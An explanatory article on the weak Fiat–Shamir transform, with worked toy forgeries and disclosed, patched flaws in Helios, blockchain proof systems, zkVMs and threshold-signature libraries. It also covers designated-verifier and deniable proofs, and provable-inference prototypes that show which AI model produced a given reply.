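1. Pick a commitment, a = 13, without working out which power of 2 it is.
2. Hash it. Suppose the output is 4, so c = 4.
3. Pick a response, z = 6.
4. Solve 2^6 = 13·y^4 for y. The left side is 18, and dividing by 13 gives y^4 = 12. Raising both sides to the third power gives y = 12^3 = 3, because y^12 is the same as y when exponents matter only modulo 11.

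The forger publishes the key 3 with the proof (13, 6). The checker hashes 13 to get 4, then computes 3^4 = 12 and 13 × 12 = 18, both modulo 23. Since 2^6 is also 18 modulo 23, the proof passes. It is supposed to show that the forger knows an x with 2^x = 3, but the forger never used one. Anyone can look up the answer, 8, in this toy group, but the forger could not find x in a group of the size used in practice. Bernhard and colleagues show that a method for extracting x from such a forger would also compute discrete logarithms.

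Hashing y as well blocks this, because the forger has to choose y before computing the challenge. Suppose the hash of the full statement for y = 3, together with the commitment 13, is 9. The checker then compares 18 with 13 × 3^9, which reduces to 4, and rejects the proof. The forger can solve the equation again for a key that fits the challenge 9, and gets y = 18. But changing the key changes the hash, so the challenge is no longer 9 and the forger has to go back to grinding.

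The weak transform is safe if somebody else fixes the statement first. Bernhard and colleagues give Schnorr signatures as an example, since a forger who wants to sign in Alice's name has to use Alice's existing key. It is also safe for a regulator who registered a company's key years ago. It becomes dangerous when the prover can choose part of the statement, as a company does when it reports the output of its own computation.

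The forger in the example lied only about knowing x, but in other protocols a forger can get a false claim accepted. Suppose the claim is that a single x satisfies both 2^x = X and 4^x = Y. The prover sends two commitments and one response, and the checker tests one equation per commitment. Suppose the forger picks the commitments 13 and 9, their joint hash is 4, and the forger again picks the response 6. Solving the first equation gives X = 3, as before, and solving the second gives Y = 12. Both checks pass, but 3 is 2^8 and 12 is 4^5, so no single x satisfies both equations in the claim. In their draft, Orrù and Yun use the same construction to explain the weak transform.

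### The Helios voting system

Proofs of this second kind helped secure real elections. In Helios, voters encrypt their ballots, and officials called trustees add up the encrypted votes and decrypt only the total. Proofs show that each ballot contains permitted votes and that the trustees decrypted the total correctly. The Université catholique de Louvain used Helios to elect its president, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used it to elect its board.

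Bernhard and colleagues found that all of Helios's proofs used the weak Fiat–Shamir transform. The hash for a ballot's proof did not cover the election's public key, so corrupt trustees could compute the hash first and choose the key afterwards. They could then prepare a ballot containing any number of votes for a candidate, with a proof that passed verification as showing either no vote or one. A single voter working with them could submit this ballot, and its proof would be indistinguishable from any other. Trustees could also prevent a result by publishing a wrong decryption with a proof that passed verification, and nobody could tell which trustee was responsible. Bernhard and colleagues successfully tested the attacks on the version of Helios then in use.

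The damage was limited because the key depends on the hash in one particular proof, so the trustees had no obvious way to prepare a second such ballot for the same election. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that the attack could not have changed the result of the Louvain election or the IACR's 2010 election, where each voter could choose only a few candidates. They were more concerned about approval voting, which the IACR used in 2011, because voters may support as many candidates as they like and a moderate number of extra votes could go unnoticed. Adding the missing values to the hash fixed the flaw without making the system less efficient.

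Later voting systems had related problems. Trail of Bits' *Serving up zero-knowledge proofs* (2021) mentions a faulty transform in a Swiss system. Belenios did not use the weak transform, but Cortier, Gaudry and Yang found in *How to fake zero-knowledge proofs, again* (2020) that someone who controlled both the voting server and the decryption trustees could still fake a proof in certain circumstances.

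### Frozen Heart

Ten years after the Helios paper, the same error was widespread in blockchain software. Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) lists seven affected repositories. The security firm called the flaw Frozen Heart, from "forging of zero knowledge proofs". The firm told the maintainers on 18 March 2022. By 12 April, four had fixed their code and ING Bank had deleted its repository, but Trail of Bits could not reach the other two.

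The original paper on Bulletproofs, a widely used proof system, recommended an insecure way of computing the hash, so programmers who followed the paper exactly produced flawed programs. The paper on PlonK, another popular system, said to hash the "transcript" without clearly stating what that included, and several teams misinterpreted this. Trail of Bits adds that most papers describe only the interactive protocol and then remark that the Fiat–Shamir transform makes it non-interactive.

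Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) studied the weak transform across modern proof systems. *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, by Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov, lists Bulletproofs, PlonK, Spartan and Hyrax among the affected systems and reports that an attacker could have used the flaw to create unlimited money on one blockchain network.

### Solana's confidential transfers

Two flaws in 2025 affected confidential transfers on the Solana blockchain, which encrypt the amounts and use proofs to show that the sums are right. A researcher reported the first on 16 April. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, engineers confirmed that the flaw let someone construct arbitrary proofs that the network would accept. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the program had left some algebraic components out of the hash, and that a skilled attacker could have created unlimited confidential tokens.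 Three security firms reviewed the patch.

On 10 June, a researcher at the firm zkSecurity reported another flaw in the same program, this time in a proof that at least one of two claims is true. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that an attacker could bypass the check on encrypted fees and so create or destroy tokens. The developers paused confidential transfers at once. In September they hired zkSecurity to review the whole system, and two consultants found no serious vulnerability in four weeks. Solana Compass' *Confidential transfers return to Solana mainnet after year long security pause* reports that the feature came back after about a year.

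The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on the second flaw, like the one on the first, reports no known exploit. This is somewhat less reassuring than it would be if transfer amounts were public, because a forged transfer with an encrypted amount may not look unusual.

### Six virtual machines

A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, runs a program and produces a proof that it ran it correctly. Sheoran and Wik, in *Unfaithful claims*, describe how their security firm, OtterSec, found the same kind of error in six zkVMs and related proof systems:

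| System | What the hash left out | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | totals that the sum-checks start from | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | a claimed sum for each part of the machine | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | public data, including the program's output | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Ceno | claimed results for memory access and table lookups | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
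| Expander | the public input | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Binius64 | the program's public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |

Expander is the Polyhedra software that had already received countermeasures against the much more intricate attack on GKR.

The earlier false proof that 1 + 2 = 5 can illustrate the error in Jolt. In that proof, the prover sent the line 8X + 7. To save space, it could send only g(0) = 7, because the checker can work out the slope from the requirement that g(0) + g(1) equal the claimed total. If the hash covers the 7 but not the claimed total, the prover can compute the hash first and then choose the total. With the total as an unknown, T, the line is 7 + (T − 14)X. If the hash output is 4, the line's value at 4 must equal f(4) = 5. Solving 7 + 4(T − 14) = 5 modulo 17 gives T = 5, so the prover claims a total of 5 and the proof passes.

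A real zkVM has many more equations, and the forger may have to solve several of them together. Sheoran and Wik found that this was still feasible in all six systems. They invite readers to make two of the old versions accept positive whole numbers that satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, which Fermat's Last Theorem rules out. On a blockchain, the same kind of error could let someone withdraw money that does not exist. Fixing each system took one or two lines of code.

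### Other ways to get the hash wrong

Leaving out one of the prover's earlier messages can be as serious as leaving out the statement. Nguyen and colleagues describe this error in SnarkJS, a toolkit on which nearly 5,400 GitHub projects depended. Its PlonK code computed some challenges from the latest message alone, so a forger could choose a later message first and then fit the earlier ones to it. The flaw lasted from May 2021 until May 2023. SnarkJS was also one of the seven Frozen Heart repositories, and this second error remained for about a year after the first was fixed.

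A program can also hash all the right values and still be insecure if it joins them without marking where each one ends. The numbers 2, 13 and 18 become 21318, but so do 21, 3 and 18, so the two lists have the same hash whatever hash function is used. Nguyen and colleagues found this error in several libraries for threshold signatures, which split a signing key among several parties so that none can sign alone. One library put a separator between the numbers, but the separator's bytes could also appear inside a number. A dishonest party could use the ambiguity to forge a proof and then recover the whole key from a single signature. Libraries maintained by Binance, Taurus and Thorchain, among others, were vulnerable in mid-2023.

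To save time, some threshold-signature libraries took a proof that needed 128 repetitions with a yes-or-no challenge and ran it once with a very large challenge instead. In this protocol, a larger challenge does not reduce the error, because one false claim passes whenever the challenge is even, which is half the time. A cheat that would expose the key after only a few signatures needs a challenge divisible by a number such as 2^32. This happens about once in four billion attempts, but after the transform a dishonest party can find such a challenge by grinding.

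### Why ordinary tests miss the error

Honest proofs still pass when the hash leaves out a value it should include. The prover's and checker's programs usually come from the same team and share the code that computes the challenge. If this code leaves out y, both programs still compute the same challenge.

Tampering with an honest proof may not reveal the problem either. In the toy group with the weak transform, suppose an honest prover with the key 13 publishes the proof (18, 3), and the hash of 18 alone is 9. If a tester replaces the key with any other number in the table, the checker rejects the proof, because only 13 satisfies the equation for those values, so the checker seems to protect the key properly. The forged proof passes because the forger solved for the key, and random changes are very unlikely to find such a solution at real sizes. A more useful test is to change the statement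 and see whether the challenge changes.

The structure of large proof systems makes programmers more likely to leave values out of the hash. Sheoran and Wik describe programs built in layers, where the programmers of each layer assume that another layer has hashed a value. Hashing also takes time, so programmers are under pressure to leave out values that seem harmless to omit.

An auditor who runs a live protocol badly misleads only themselves and whoever trusts their report, but a flaw in a public checker can mislead everyone who uses it. If twenty regulators run the same flawed checker on a forged proof that exploits the flaw, all twenty accept it, and their agreement adds no evidence that the proof is valid.

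A corrected checker computes different challenges, so it rejects proofs made with the flawed version, whether honest or forged. An old proof is still good evidence only if the prover could not have seen the challenge before choosing the values omitted from the hash. Otherwise, the prover has to produce a new proof, which it can do only if it has kept the data needed to make one.

### Deciding what goes into the hash

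The best protection against omissions is a written list of everything to hash, in order. Trail of Bits' rule of thumb is to include every public value in the statement and every public value that the prover computes for the proof. Sheoran and Wik add that if a value affects one of the checker's equations, the program must hash it before computing the challenge used in that equation.

Orrù and Yun turn these rules into a fixed procedure. For the Schnorr example, it amounts to hashing the following:

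1. a label for the proof system and the application,
2. the statement, including the numbers 2, 13 and 23,
3. the commitment.

The draft also defines "transcript", the word that misled the PlonK programmers, as the messages between prover and verifier, without the statement or the label. Hashing only this transcript would produce the weak transform, so the draft separately requires the statement and the label to be hashed.

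The label must identify the website or company that uses the proof, the protocol, the hash function, and how the program converts messages to bytes and hash outputs to challenges. Orrù and Yun also recommend a version number. Two programs that compute challenges differently then have different labels, so a proof made for one fails in the other.

To prevent ambiguity, the draft requires that the encoding of one value never be the beginning of another value's encoding. A program can do this by giving every number a fixed length or by writing the length in front. Each value must also have only one valid encoding, and the checker must reject a proof with extra bytes at the end. Otherwise, someone could change the bytes of a valid proof without making it invalid.

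Orrù and Yun also advise programmers to hash each message in the same function call that writes it into the proof or reads it back, so they cannot add a message to the proof and forget to hash it. This design does not cover the statement, which the checker receives separately. Sheoran and Wik point out that Binius64 was largely built around such a design and still did not hash the public inputs.

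Even a careful list of what a proof covers can leave out details that its users need checked. The *VRMaaS* experiments took an ordinary proof of a score from a reward model, which rates other models' answers, and changed details attached to the proof, such as the request or model version it supposedly belonged to. The proof stayed valid after six kinds of substitution because its statement did not include these details. A buyer who cares which model produced the score needs that information in the statement, where the checker can test it.

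### The draft internet standard

*Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, version 04, is dated 2 November 2026 and expires on 6 May 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The Crypto Forum Research Group, part of the Internet Research Task Force, is developing it as an informational document. It is not yet a standard and can still change, so a regulator who wants to require it today would have to name the exact version.

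The draft specifies two hash functions, SHAKE128 and TurboSHAKE128, both intended for 128-bit security. Many existing systems use other hash functions and encodings, and would have to change their proofs to follow the draft exactly. New failures are still appearing, and the draft's list of them includes a 2026 vulnerability in the proof library Plonky3, where different inputs could lead to the same challenge.

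Its sample proofs may help even before many systems adopt it. Trail of Bits argues that published test values could nearly eliminate errors in the transform, because a program that hashes the wrong inputs gets the wrong challenge and fails the test. But somebody has to produce correct values for every proof system, which Trail of Bits thought unlikely in 2022.

### Independent and machine-checked verifiers

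A second checker, written from the specification by another team, can reveal an omission the first time both programs check an honest proof. If one program hashes y and the other doesn't, they compute different challenges, and almost every proof that passes in one will fail in the other. This works only if the teams write the code for the hash separately, because shared code would put the same errors in both checkers.

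Separate teams can make the same mistake. Two teams that had followed the original Bulletproofs paper would have agreed with each other and both been wrong, so the specification needs its own review. Sheoran and Wik found one kind of error in six separate codebases, so the teams' failure rates should not be multiplied as if they were independent. Code audits also help. Trail of Bits observed that most of the correct implementations it examined came from groups that had internal and usually external audits.

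A machine-checked verifier comes with a proof that it rejects false statements, except with a stated probability, and a computer has checked every step. This removes errors in the reasoning, but readers still have to check what the theorem covers. Non-adaptive soundness, for example, holds even for the weak transform, because the forger has to fix the statement before computing any hashes. The theorem must therefore cover forgers who choose the statement after computing hashes.

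The theorem also usually describes a mathematical model of the verifier, as with the computer-checked bound for Longfellow. If the model hashes the public input and the program doesn't, the program accepts forgeries even though the theorem is true. Developers can narrow this gap by generating the program from the model or by proving the theorem about the code itself, but they still rely on the compiler and the code that reads the proof file. Orrù and Yun warn that a false length value in that file can make the checks trivial or exhaust the computer's memory before the checks begin. A theorem that assumes the program has read the numbers correctly does not cover this, so even a machine-checked verifier needs tests with deliberately malformed proofs.

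## Proofs meant to convince only one party

A publicly verifiable proof convinces everyone who obtains it, including people the prover never meant to convince. A company may want to show its auditor that it has repaired a flaw in an AI system without giving the auditor anything that would convince a competitor or an opponent in court. Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo (1996) give two older examples in *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications*. A software vendor wants only paying customers to be able to confirm that its programs are authentic and free of viruses. An election office wants to prove to voters that it counted their votes, but if voters could pass that proof on, a coercer could demand it to check how they voted.

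A live protocol meets this need only if the verifier is honest. An honest verifier's transcript convinces no outsider, but a verifier that wants lasting evidence can take its challenges from a hash function or a third party.

### Verifiers that hash the commitment

Suppose a company runs the small Schnorr protocol with an auditor and sends the commitment 18. The auditor should pick a random challenge, but instead it hashes the statement with 18, gets 9 as in the earlier table, and sends that. The company answers 3. The auditor then holds (18, 3), the same Fiat–Shamir proof the company could have written alone, and anyone can check it.

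The company cannot detect the trick because the outputs of a good hash function look like random challenges. Monnerat and colleagues therefore consider zero knowledge against an honest verifier insufficient for passports, since a dishonest reader may scan them.

The simulator that writes transcripts backwards does not work for this auditor. It chose the commitment 13 to fit the challenge 5, but the auditor would answer with the hash, 2. Like a grinding forger, the simulator has to retry until the two match, which is infeasible with 128-bit challenges. A simulator that did much better could be used to forge Fiat–Shamir proofs.

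Goldreich and Krawczyk turned this conflict into a general theorem in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*. It covers public-coin proofs with a negligible soundness error and a number of messages that does not grow with the statement. If one simulator can imitate every verifier just by running it, without looking at its code, then a computer can quickly decide whether the statement is true without any prover.

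Rotem gives a version of the argument that uses the Fiat–Shamir transform directly. An algorithm runs the simulator on a statement, supplies a random challenge whenever the simulator needs the verifier's reply, and then checks whether the resulting transcript passes.

- If the statement is true, the transcript should almost always pass, because a real prover would satisfy a verifier that hashes.
- If the statement is false, a passing transcript would be a false Fiat–Shamir proof. The soundness of the transform makes this very unlikely.

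The test therefore separates true statements from false ones. It doesn't help with Schnorr's protocol, where some x always exists, so Rotem instead treats the simulator as a forger and extracts x from it, which should be infeasible. Rotem also rules out simulators that work in any group without using how its elements are represented. A simulator for Schnorr's protocol would have to exploit both the verifier's code and the particular group, which Rotem thinks is unlikely.

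The theorem does not cover Barak's 2001 protocol, because that protocol's simulator uses the verifier's code. The protocol lets the prover commit to a program that predicts the challenge. A verifier gains nothing by computing its challenge with a hash, since anyone can forge the resulting public proof.

### Short challenges in sequence

One remedy is to make each challenge short enough to guess and to repeat the protocol until the total error is small. A simulator can then retry each round until its guess matches the verifier's hash, keep that round, and go on to the next. Because a cheating prover could forge a transcript in the same way, a transcript of successive runs is unsafe as a public proof and is also deniable.

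The table shows the cost of fabricating a transcript when the live error is 2^−128.

| Bits per challenge | Successive rounds | Average attempts to fabricate the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 256 |
| 8 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 8 | 524,288 |
| 32 | 4 | about 17 billion |
| 128 | 1 | 2^128 |

The rounds must run one after another. If the prover sent all sixteen commitments of the 8-bit version together, the verifier could derive all the challenges from one hash, and a forger would have to guess 128 bits at once. Goldreich and Krawczyk's theorem applies to such parallel versions, including those of the standard proofs about squares and isomorphic graphs.

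Even short challenges may leave some evidence. Fiat and Shamir recommended 18 bits per round, and a later proposal raised this to 20 bits to reduce communication. A computer can normally run through the million or so attempts needed to forge a 20-bit round quickly. But Naccache and Yifrach-Stav point out that the verifier can deliberately use a slow hash function, which a forger has to compute for every attempt but the verifier computes only once per round.

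If one hash takes ten seconds, fabricating a single round on one machine takes about 43 minutes with 8-bit challenges, 30 days with 18 bits, 121 days with 20 bits and almost 350,000 years with 40 bits. A thousand machines would reduce the 121 days to about three hours, so the transcript's value as evidence depends on how much computing power an outsider thinks a forger would use. The prover can limit that value by keeping the challenges to a few bits and ending the session if a challenge takes too long to arrive.

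### Making the verifier commit first

The other remedy stops the verifier from basing its challenge on the prover's commitment.

1. The verifier picks its challenge and sends a commitment to it, which works like a sealed envelope.
2. The prover sends its own commitment.
3. The verifier opens the envelope, and the prover checks that the challenge matches.
4. The prover responds.

An auditor that has sealed the challenge 5 cannot change it to 9 after seeing the 18. The verifier now keeps a secret during the protocol, so the theorem about public coins no longer applies. Protocols with public coins can prove the same claims as protocols with private coins, but Goldreich and Krawczyk see their result as good reason to believe that zero-knowledge proofs with few messages need private coins.

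Sealing the challenge makes simulation possible again. The simulator sends a meaningless commitment, waits for the verifier to reveal the challenge, 5, and rewinds the verifier to just after it sent the envelope. The simulator then picks the response 9, computes the matching commitment, 13, and sends that instead. The verifier has to open the same envelope, so the challenge is 5 again and the transcript passes.

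*How To Construct Constant-Round Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems for NP* (Goldreich and Kahan, 1996) applies this idea to every claim that has an efficiently checkable witness. The envelope in its protocol contains no information about the challenge, so even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot learn the challenge early. With an ordinary envelope, such a prover could do so, and the protocol would be only an argument.

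A verifier that sometimes refuses to open its envelope makes the simulation harder. Suppose it opens with probability 2^−100 after a meaningless commitment and 2^−200 after a matching one. The difference is far too small to notice. But if the verifier opens after the meaningless commitment, the simulator needs about 2^200 attempts to get it to open after a matching one. This happens with probability 2^−100, so the average is still about 2^100 attempts. To avoid this, Goldreich and Kahan's simulator estimates how often the verifier opens after a meaningless commitment and uses the estimate to limit its later attempts. It starts a long search only in the rare runs where the verifier opened at first, so the average time stays reasonable.

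The protocol needs a further change for claims about knowledge, because the envelope also prevents the usual way of extracting x, which is to rerun the prover with a different challenge.

### A third party on the line

A sealed challenge does not show who chose it. Suppose a competitor is secretly on the phone with the auditor while the company runs Schnorr's protocol. The company sends 16, the auditor reads it out, and the competitor picks 3. The auditor sends 3 to the company and reads the response to the competitor. The competitor now has the same reason to believe the claim as an honest verifier would, without having to trust the auditor's choice of challenges. If the protocol requires the challenge to be sealed in an envelope, the competitor can prepare that too.

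This does not contradict zero knowledge, because the simulator relies on rewinding the auditor and cannot rewind the competitor on the phone. After the call, the competitor's recording is no more convincing to other people than any other transcript.

A proof that is non-transferable after the session may therefore still be transferable during it. Monnerat and colleagues distinguish offline non-transferability from the stronger property, which they call full non-transferability.

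Chaum and van Antwerpen introduced undeniable signatures in 1989. Nobody can check such a signature without the signer's help, but the signer still does not control who becomes convinced. Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch (2003) explain that the signer does not know whom it is convincing, which allows blackmail and relay attacks. Several hidden verifiers can even choose the challenge together so that none of them controls it, and one conversation with the signer then convinces them all.

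Naccache and Yifrach-Stav suggest that a trusted online agency could help verifiers in this way. It could choose a challenge for each commitment it receives and sign the pair. If the challenges were short, it would also have to record how many commitments the verifier had submitted, because a forger could submit several hundred and keep one that received a convenient challenge.

Full non-transferability requires the prover to identify the verifier, so verifiers need public keys that the prover can check. Monnerat and colleagues decided against this for passports. Under the European scheme they examined, a passport would check readers' keys only in countries that had an agreement with its home country, so its holder would be unprotected elsewhere. They settled for the offline property, which doesn't require readers to have keys, and designed protocols in which the passport's chip performs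 a single modular exponentiation.

### Zero knowledge without deniability

A Fiat–Shamir proof can be zero-knowledge in the random oracle model even though its recipient can forward it to anyone. The simulator in that model chooses some of the oracle's answers, but the recipient cannot choose the outputs of the agreed hash function. The simulator's existence therefore does not show that the recipient could have written the proof.

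Pass proposed a stricter definition in *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model* (2003). The simulator may see which inputs the verifier gives to the oracle, but it may not choose the answers. It must work with almost every fixed oracle, so a verifier could run it in practice. A protocol that meets this definition is deniable, because its transcript is not evidence that the conversation took place.

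A single message from the prover can never be deniable in this sense, except for claims that anyone could decide without a proof. Pass showed that two messages are enough:

1. The verifier sends a puzzle, together with a proof that it knows the answer.
2. The prover sends a proof that either the statement is true or the prover knows the answer to the puzzle.

The second message does not reveal which of the two is true. The verifier believes the statement because it kept the answer to itself. An outsider has no reason to believe it, since the verifier could have used the answer to write both messages. To prove that it knows the answer, the verifier has to commit to values by hashing them. The simulator watches the verifier's calls to the oracle, sees those values among the inputs, and uses them to find the answer. A real verifier can see its own hash calls, so it could do the same.

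This does not prevent relaying. A hidden third party can make up the puzzle, keep the answer, and have the verifier pass the puzzle on.

Pass obtained mostly negative results for a different setup, in which everyone uses one random string published in advance. Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs can consist of a single message in this setting, but here too the simulator chooses the public string. When Pass required the simulator to work with a string that was already fixed, the known limits on proofs without a shared string applied again, including Goldreich and Krawczyk's limit on public-coin proofs.

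### A proof for one chosen verifier

Jakobsson and colleagues designed a designated-verifier proof, a single message that convinces only its chosen recipient, Bob. In their words, the prover shows that "either Θ is true, or I am Bob", where Θ is the statement being proved and being Bob means knowing his secret key. Bob could have used that key to forge the proof, so it convinces no one else.

The Schnorr example can be turned into such a proof. The company still has the secret 7 and the public key 13. The auditor has the secret key 3 and the public key 2^3 = 8. The company writes the proof as follows.

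1. It picks random numbers w = 4 and v = 2 and computes u = 2^w · 8^v, which is 12 modulo 23. This is a commitment to w.
2. It picks r = 6 and computes the usual commitment, a = 2^6 = 18.
3. It hashes the statement, the auditor's key, 12 and 18. Suppose the result is 5. The challenge is the hash plus w, or 5 + 4 = 9.
4. It computes the usual response, 6 + 9 × 7 = 69, which leaves 3 modulo 11.
5. It sends w, v, a and the response: (4, 2, 18, 3).

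The auditor recomputes u = 12, hashes to get 5, and adds 4 to get the challenge 9. It then tests whether 2^3 equals 18 × 13^9. Both sides leave a remainder of 8, so the proof passes.

Adding w to the hash gives the auditor a way to cheat that the company does not have. Anyone who can open u in two ways can compute the auditor's secret key. For example, (w, v) = (4, 2) and (1, 3) both give u = 12, and (4 − 1)/(3 − 2) is the key, 3. The company does not know the key, so it must choose w before it computes the hash. For the company, the challenge is therefore as unpredictable as in an ordinary Fiat–Shamir proof.

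The auditor can open u to any value of w, so it can choose the challenge first:

1. It picks the challenge 5 and the response 9 and works backwards to the commitment 13, as the earlier forger did.
2. It picks u = 2^8 = 3 without deciding on w.
3. It hashes the statement, its own key, 3 and 13. Suppose the result is 7.
4. It needs 7 + w to equal 5 modulo 11, so w = 9. To make 2^9 · 8^v equal 2^8, it solves 9 + 3v = 8 modulo 11 and gets v = 7.

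The forged proof, (9, 7, 13, 9), passes the same test because both sides equal 6. The company and the auditor each make three random choices from eleven numbers, and each is equally likely to produce any of the same 1,331 proofs. An outsider therefore cannot tell which of them wrote a given proof. The auditor knows that the company wrote it, because the auditor did not and nobody else has the auditor's key.

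A hidden third party gains nothing by suggesting challenges during the session, because the auditor contributes no challenge. Jakobsson and colleagues note that the method gives an argument rather than a strict proof, since a prover with enough computing power could calculate the auditor's secret key from its public key. Their original formula hashes only the commitments. A version used today should also hash the statement and the verifier's key, to avoid the weak Fiat–Shamir transform.

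They applied the method to undeniable signatures, which makes it useful for contracts. A company can sign a contract and send its partner a designated proof that the signature is valid. The partner can rely on the proof immediately but cannot use it to convince anyone else. If a dispute arises, the company can agree to confirm the signature to a judge.

### Shared, stolen and missing keys

The method depends on the auditor being able to forge the proof. Even if the auditor gives the competitor its secret key, the proof will not convince the competitor, because the auditor could still have written it. Jakobsson and colleagues stress that the proof convinces only the designated verifier, even if that verifier reveals all its secrets.

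The result changes if neither the auditor nor the competitor ever had the whole key. Suppose the auditor picks the number 1, the competitor picks 2, and they publish 2^1 · 2^2 = 8 as the auditor's key without telling each other their numbers. Neither can forge a proof alone, and each knows it did not help the other forge one, so one proof from the company convinces both. A software vendor could lose sales this way if several buyers posed as one customer.

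The auditor could also publish a key whose secret it demonstrably does not know, for example by hashing a well-known phrase and using the result as its public key. At realistic key sizes, nobody could compute the matching secret, so everyone would know that the auditor cannot forge a proof. The designated proof would then convince anyone who read it.

The company can guard against a key of this kind by asking the auditor to prove that it knows the secret. It can also encrypt part of the proof so that only somebody with the secret can read it. An auditor and a competitor who have split a key could still prove knowledge of the secret by answering together. Jakobsson and colleagues therefore suggest that verifiers prove knowledge of their keys during registration, while they can communicate only with the registration authority. Verifiers can instead give the secret key to the authority, which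 must then neither leak it nor use it.

Theft of the auditor's key mainly harms the auditor. Anyone who obtains the key, including a dishonest company, can write a false proof that the auditor would believe. Once the auditor suspects a theft, it has to stop accepting new proofs under that key. The theft does not make any proof more convincing to outsiders, because the thief is now another person who could have forged it.

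Splitting a key can also be useful when the company knows about it. To convince three auditors and nobody else, the company can multiply their public keys together and use the product in the proof. Only all three together could forge such a proof, so each auditor can rely on it if its own part of the key is secret. Outsiders can't rule out that all three conspired. Damgård, Haagh and colleagues study a related problem in group messaging in *Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures*. Members should be able to tell who sent a message, and even other members should be unable to forge one, but no record should later convince outsiders of who sent it.

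A verifier's reputation for honesty weakens designation. If everyone believes that the auditor would never forge a proof, a leaked proof convinces outsiders even though the auditor could have forged it. Jakobsson and colleagues' basic version assumes that outsiders do not trust the verifier this much, since otherwise they could take its word that the statement is true. For verifiers who are trusted this much, they propose a stronger version in which the prover encrypts the proof with the verifier's public key. Anyone who intercepts the encrypted proof cannot distinguish it from random data, and an honest verifier will not decrypt it for them. In *Efficient Designated Verifier Signatures*, Saeednia and colleagues achieve a similar effect with a scheme based on Schnorr signatures, where nobody else can check a signature without the chosen verifier's help.

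No version protects against someone who controls everything the verifier does. Jakobsson and colleagues exclude an attacker who locks the verifier up and dictates its calculations, because that attacker has in effect become the verifier. An auditor could voluntarily create similar conditions by keeping its key in tamper-proof hardware that accepts proofs but is programmed never to forge them. Outsiders who trusted the hardware would then have reason to believe any proof addressed to that key.

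## Public proofs of what an AI model computed

When a customer pays to use an AI model over the internet, nothing in the reply shows which model wrote it. The provider may have used a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or an intruder may have altered the reply on the provider's server. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes both risks and warns that the quality of a reply is unreliable evidence of its origin. To address these risks, Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the firm StarkWare. This research prototype, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, produces a publicly verifiable proof that a particular model generated a particular output.

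A language model is a long calculation that uses billions of fixed numbers, called weights. It scores every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A proof has to show that the provider did this calculation correctly with the right weights, usually without revealing them.

### From the weights to a checked reply

Suppose a tiny model reads a request as the numbers 3 and 2 and can only reply "yes" or "no". Its secret weights are 4 and 1 for "yes", and 1 and 5 for "no". Before any request arrives, the provider publishes a commitment to these four weights.

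The model computes a raw score for each reply. "Yes" gets 3·4 + 2·1 = 14 and "no" gets 3·1 + 2·5 = 13. To keep the numbers small, it divides each score by 4 and rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves rounding up. The final scores are 4 and 3, so the model replies "yes".

To prove this, the provider records every intermediate value and writes each step as an equation, sometimes with a limit on the values:

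| Step | Equations | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 14 = 3·4 + 2·1 and 13 = 3·1 + 2·5 | scores between 0 and 16 |
| Rounding | 14 + 2 = 4·4 + 0 and 13 + 2 = 4·3 + 3 | remainders between 0 and 3 |
| Choice of reply | 4 = 3 + 1 | the difference, 1, is not negative |

The limits are as important as the equations. If the arithmetic is modulo 17, 13 and 30 are the same, so a cheating provider could claim that the raw score for "no" is 30 instead of 13. That rounds to 8, which beats the 4 for "yes". The limit on raw scores rules out 30. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, a paper on a similar proof system, that this problem is serious for full-size models. Sable calculates modulo a prime of about 2^31, and a single sum in a large model can reach 2^29 or 2^30, so every equation needs limits that stop the numbers from wrapping around. Some steps, such as exponentials, have no convenient equation.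 For these, Sable and FlashProve both use tables of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table.

The provider then commits to the intermediate values and hashes that commitment together with the statement, which must include the request, the reply and the commitment to the weights. The hash gives a challenge, t, that lets the checker test many equations at once. Each equation's error is the difference between its two sides, which should be zero. The checker multiplies the second error by t, the third by t², and so on, and tests whether the total is zero. Suppose that in a false proof the first two equations have errors of 3 and 5 modulo 17, and the rest are correct. The total is 3 + 5t, which is zero only when t = 13, so the test detects the false proof for 16 of the 17 possible challenges. A real system uses far larger numbers, and further challenges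 to check the limits, the tables and the link to the committed weights.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), anyone who has the commitment, the request and the reply can check a FlashProve proof without the weights or expensive equipment.

### What a proof costs

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token uses only part of the network, here about 17 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports these results for a prover with one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU):

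| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed | about 110 tokens a second |
| Proof size for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Time to commit to the weights | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |

The speed of 110 tokens a second counts all the text the prover processes, including the customer's prompt. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, at the end of a 1,024-token window. Anthropic also tested a mode that checks every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed, but Solberg notes that this mode applies a looser test to each token.

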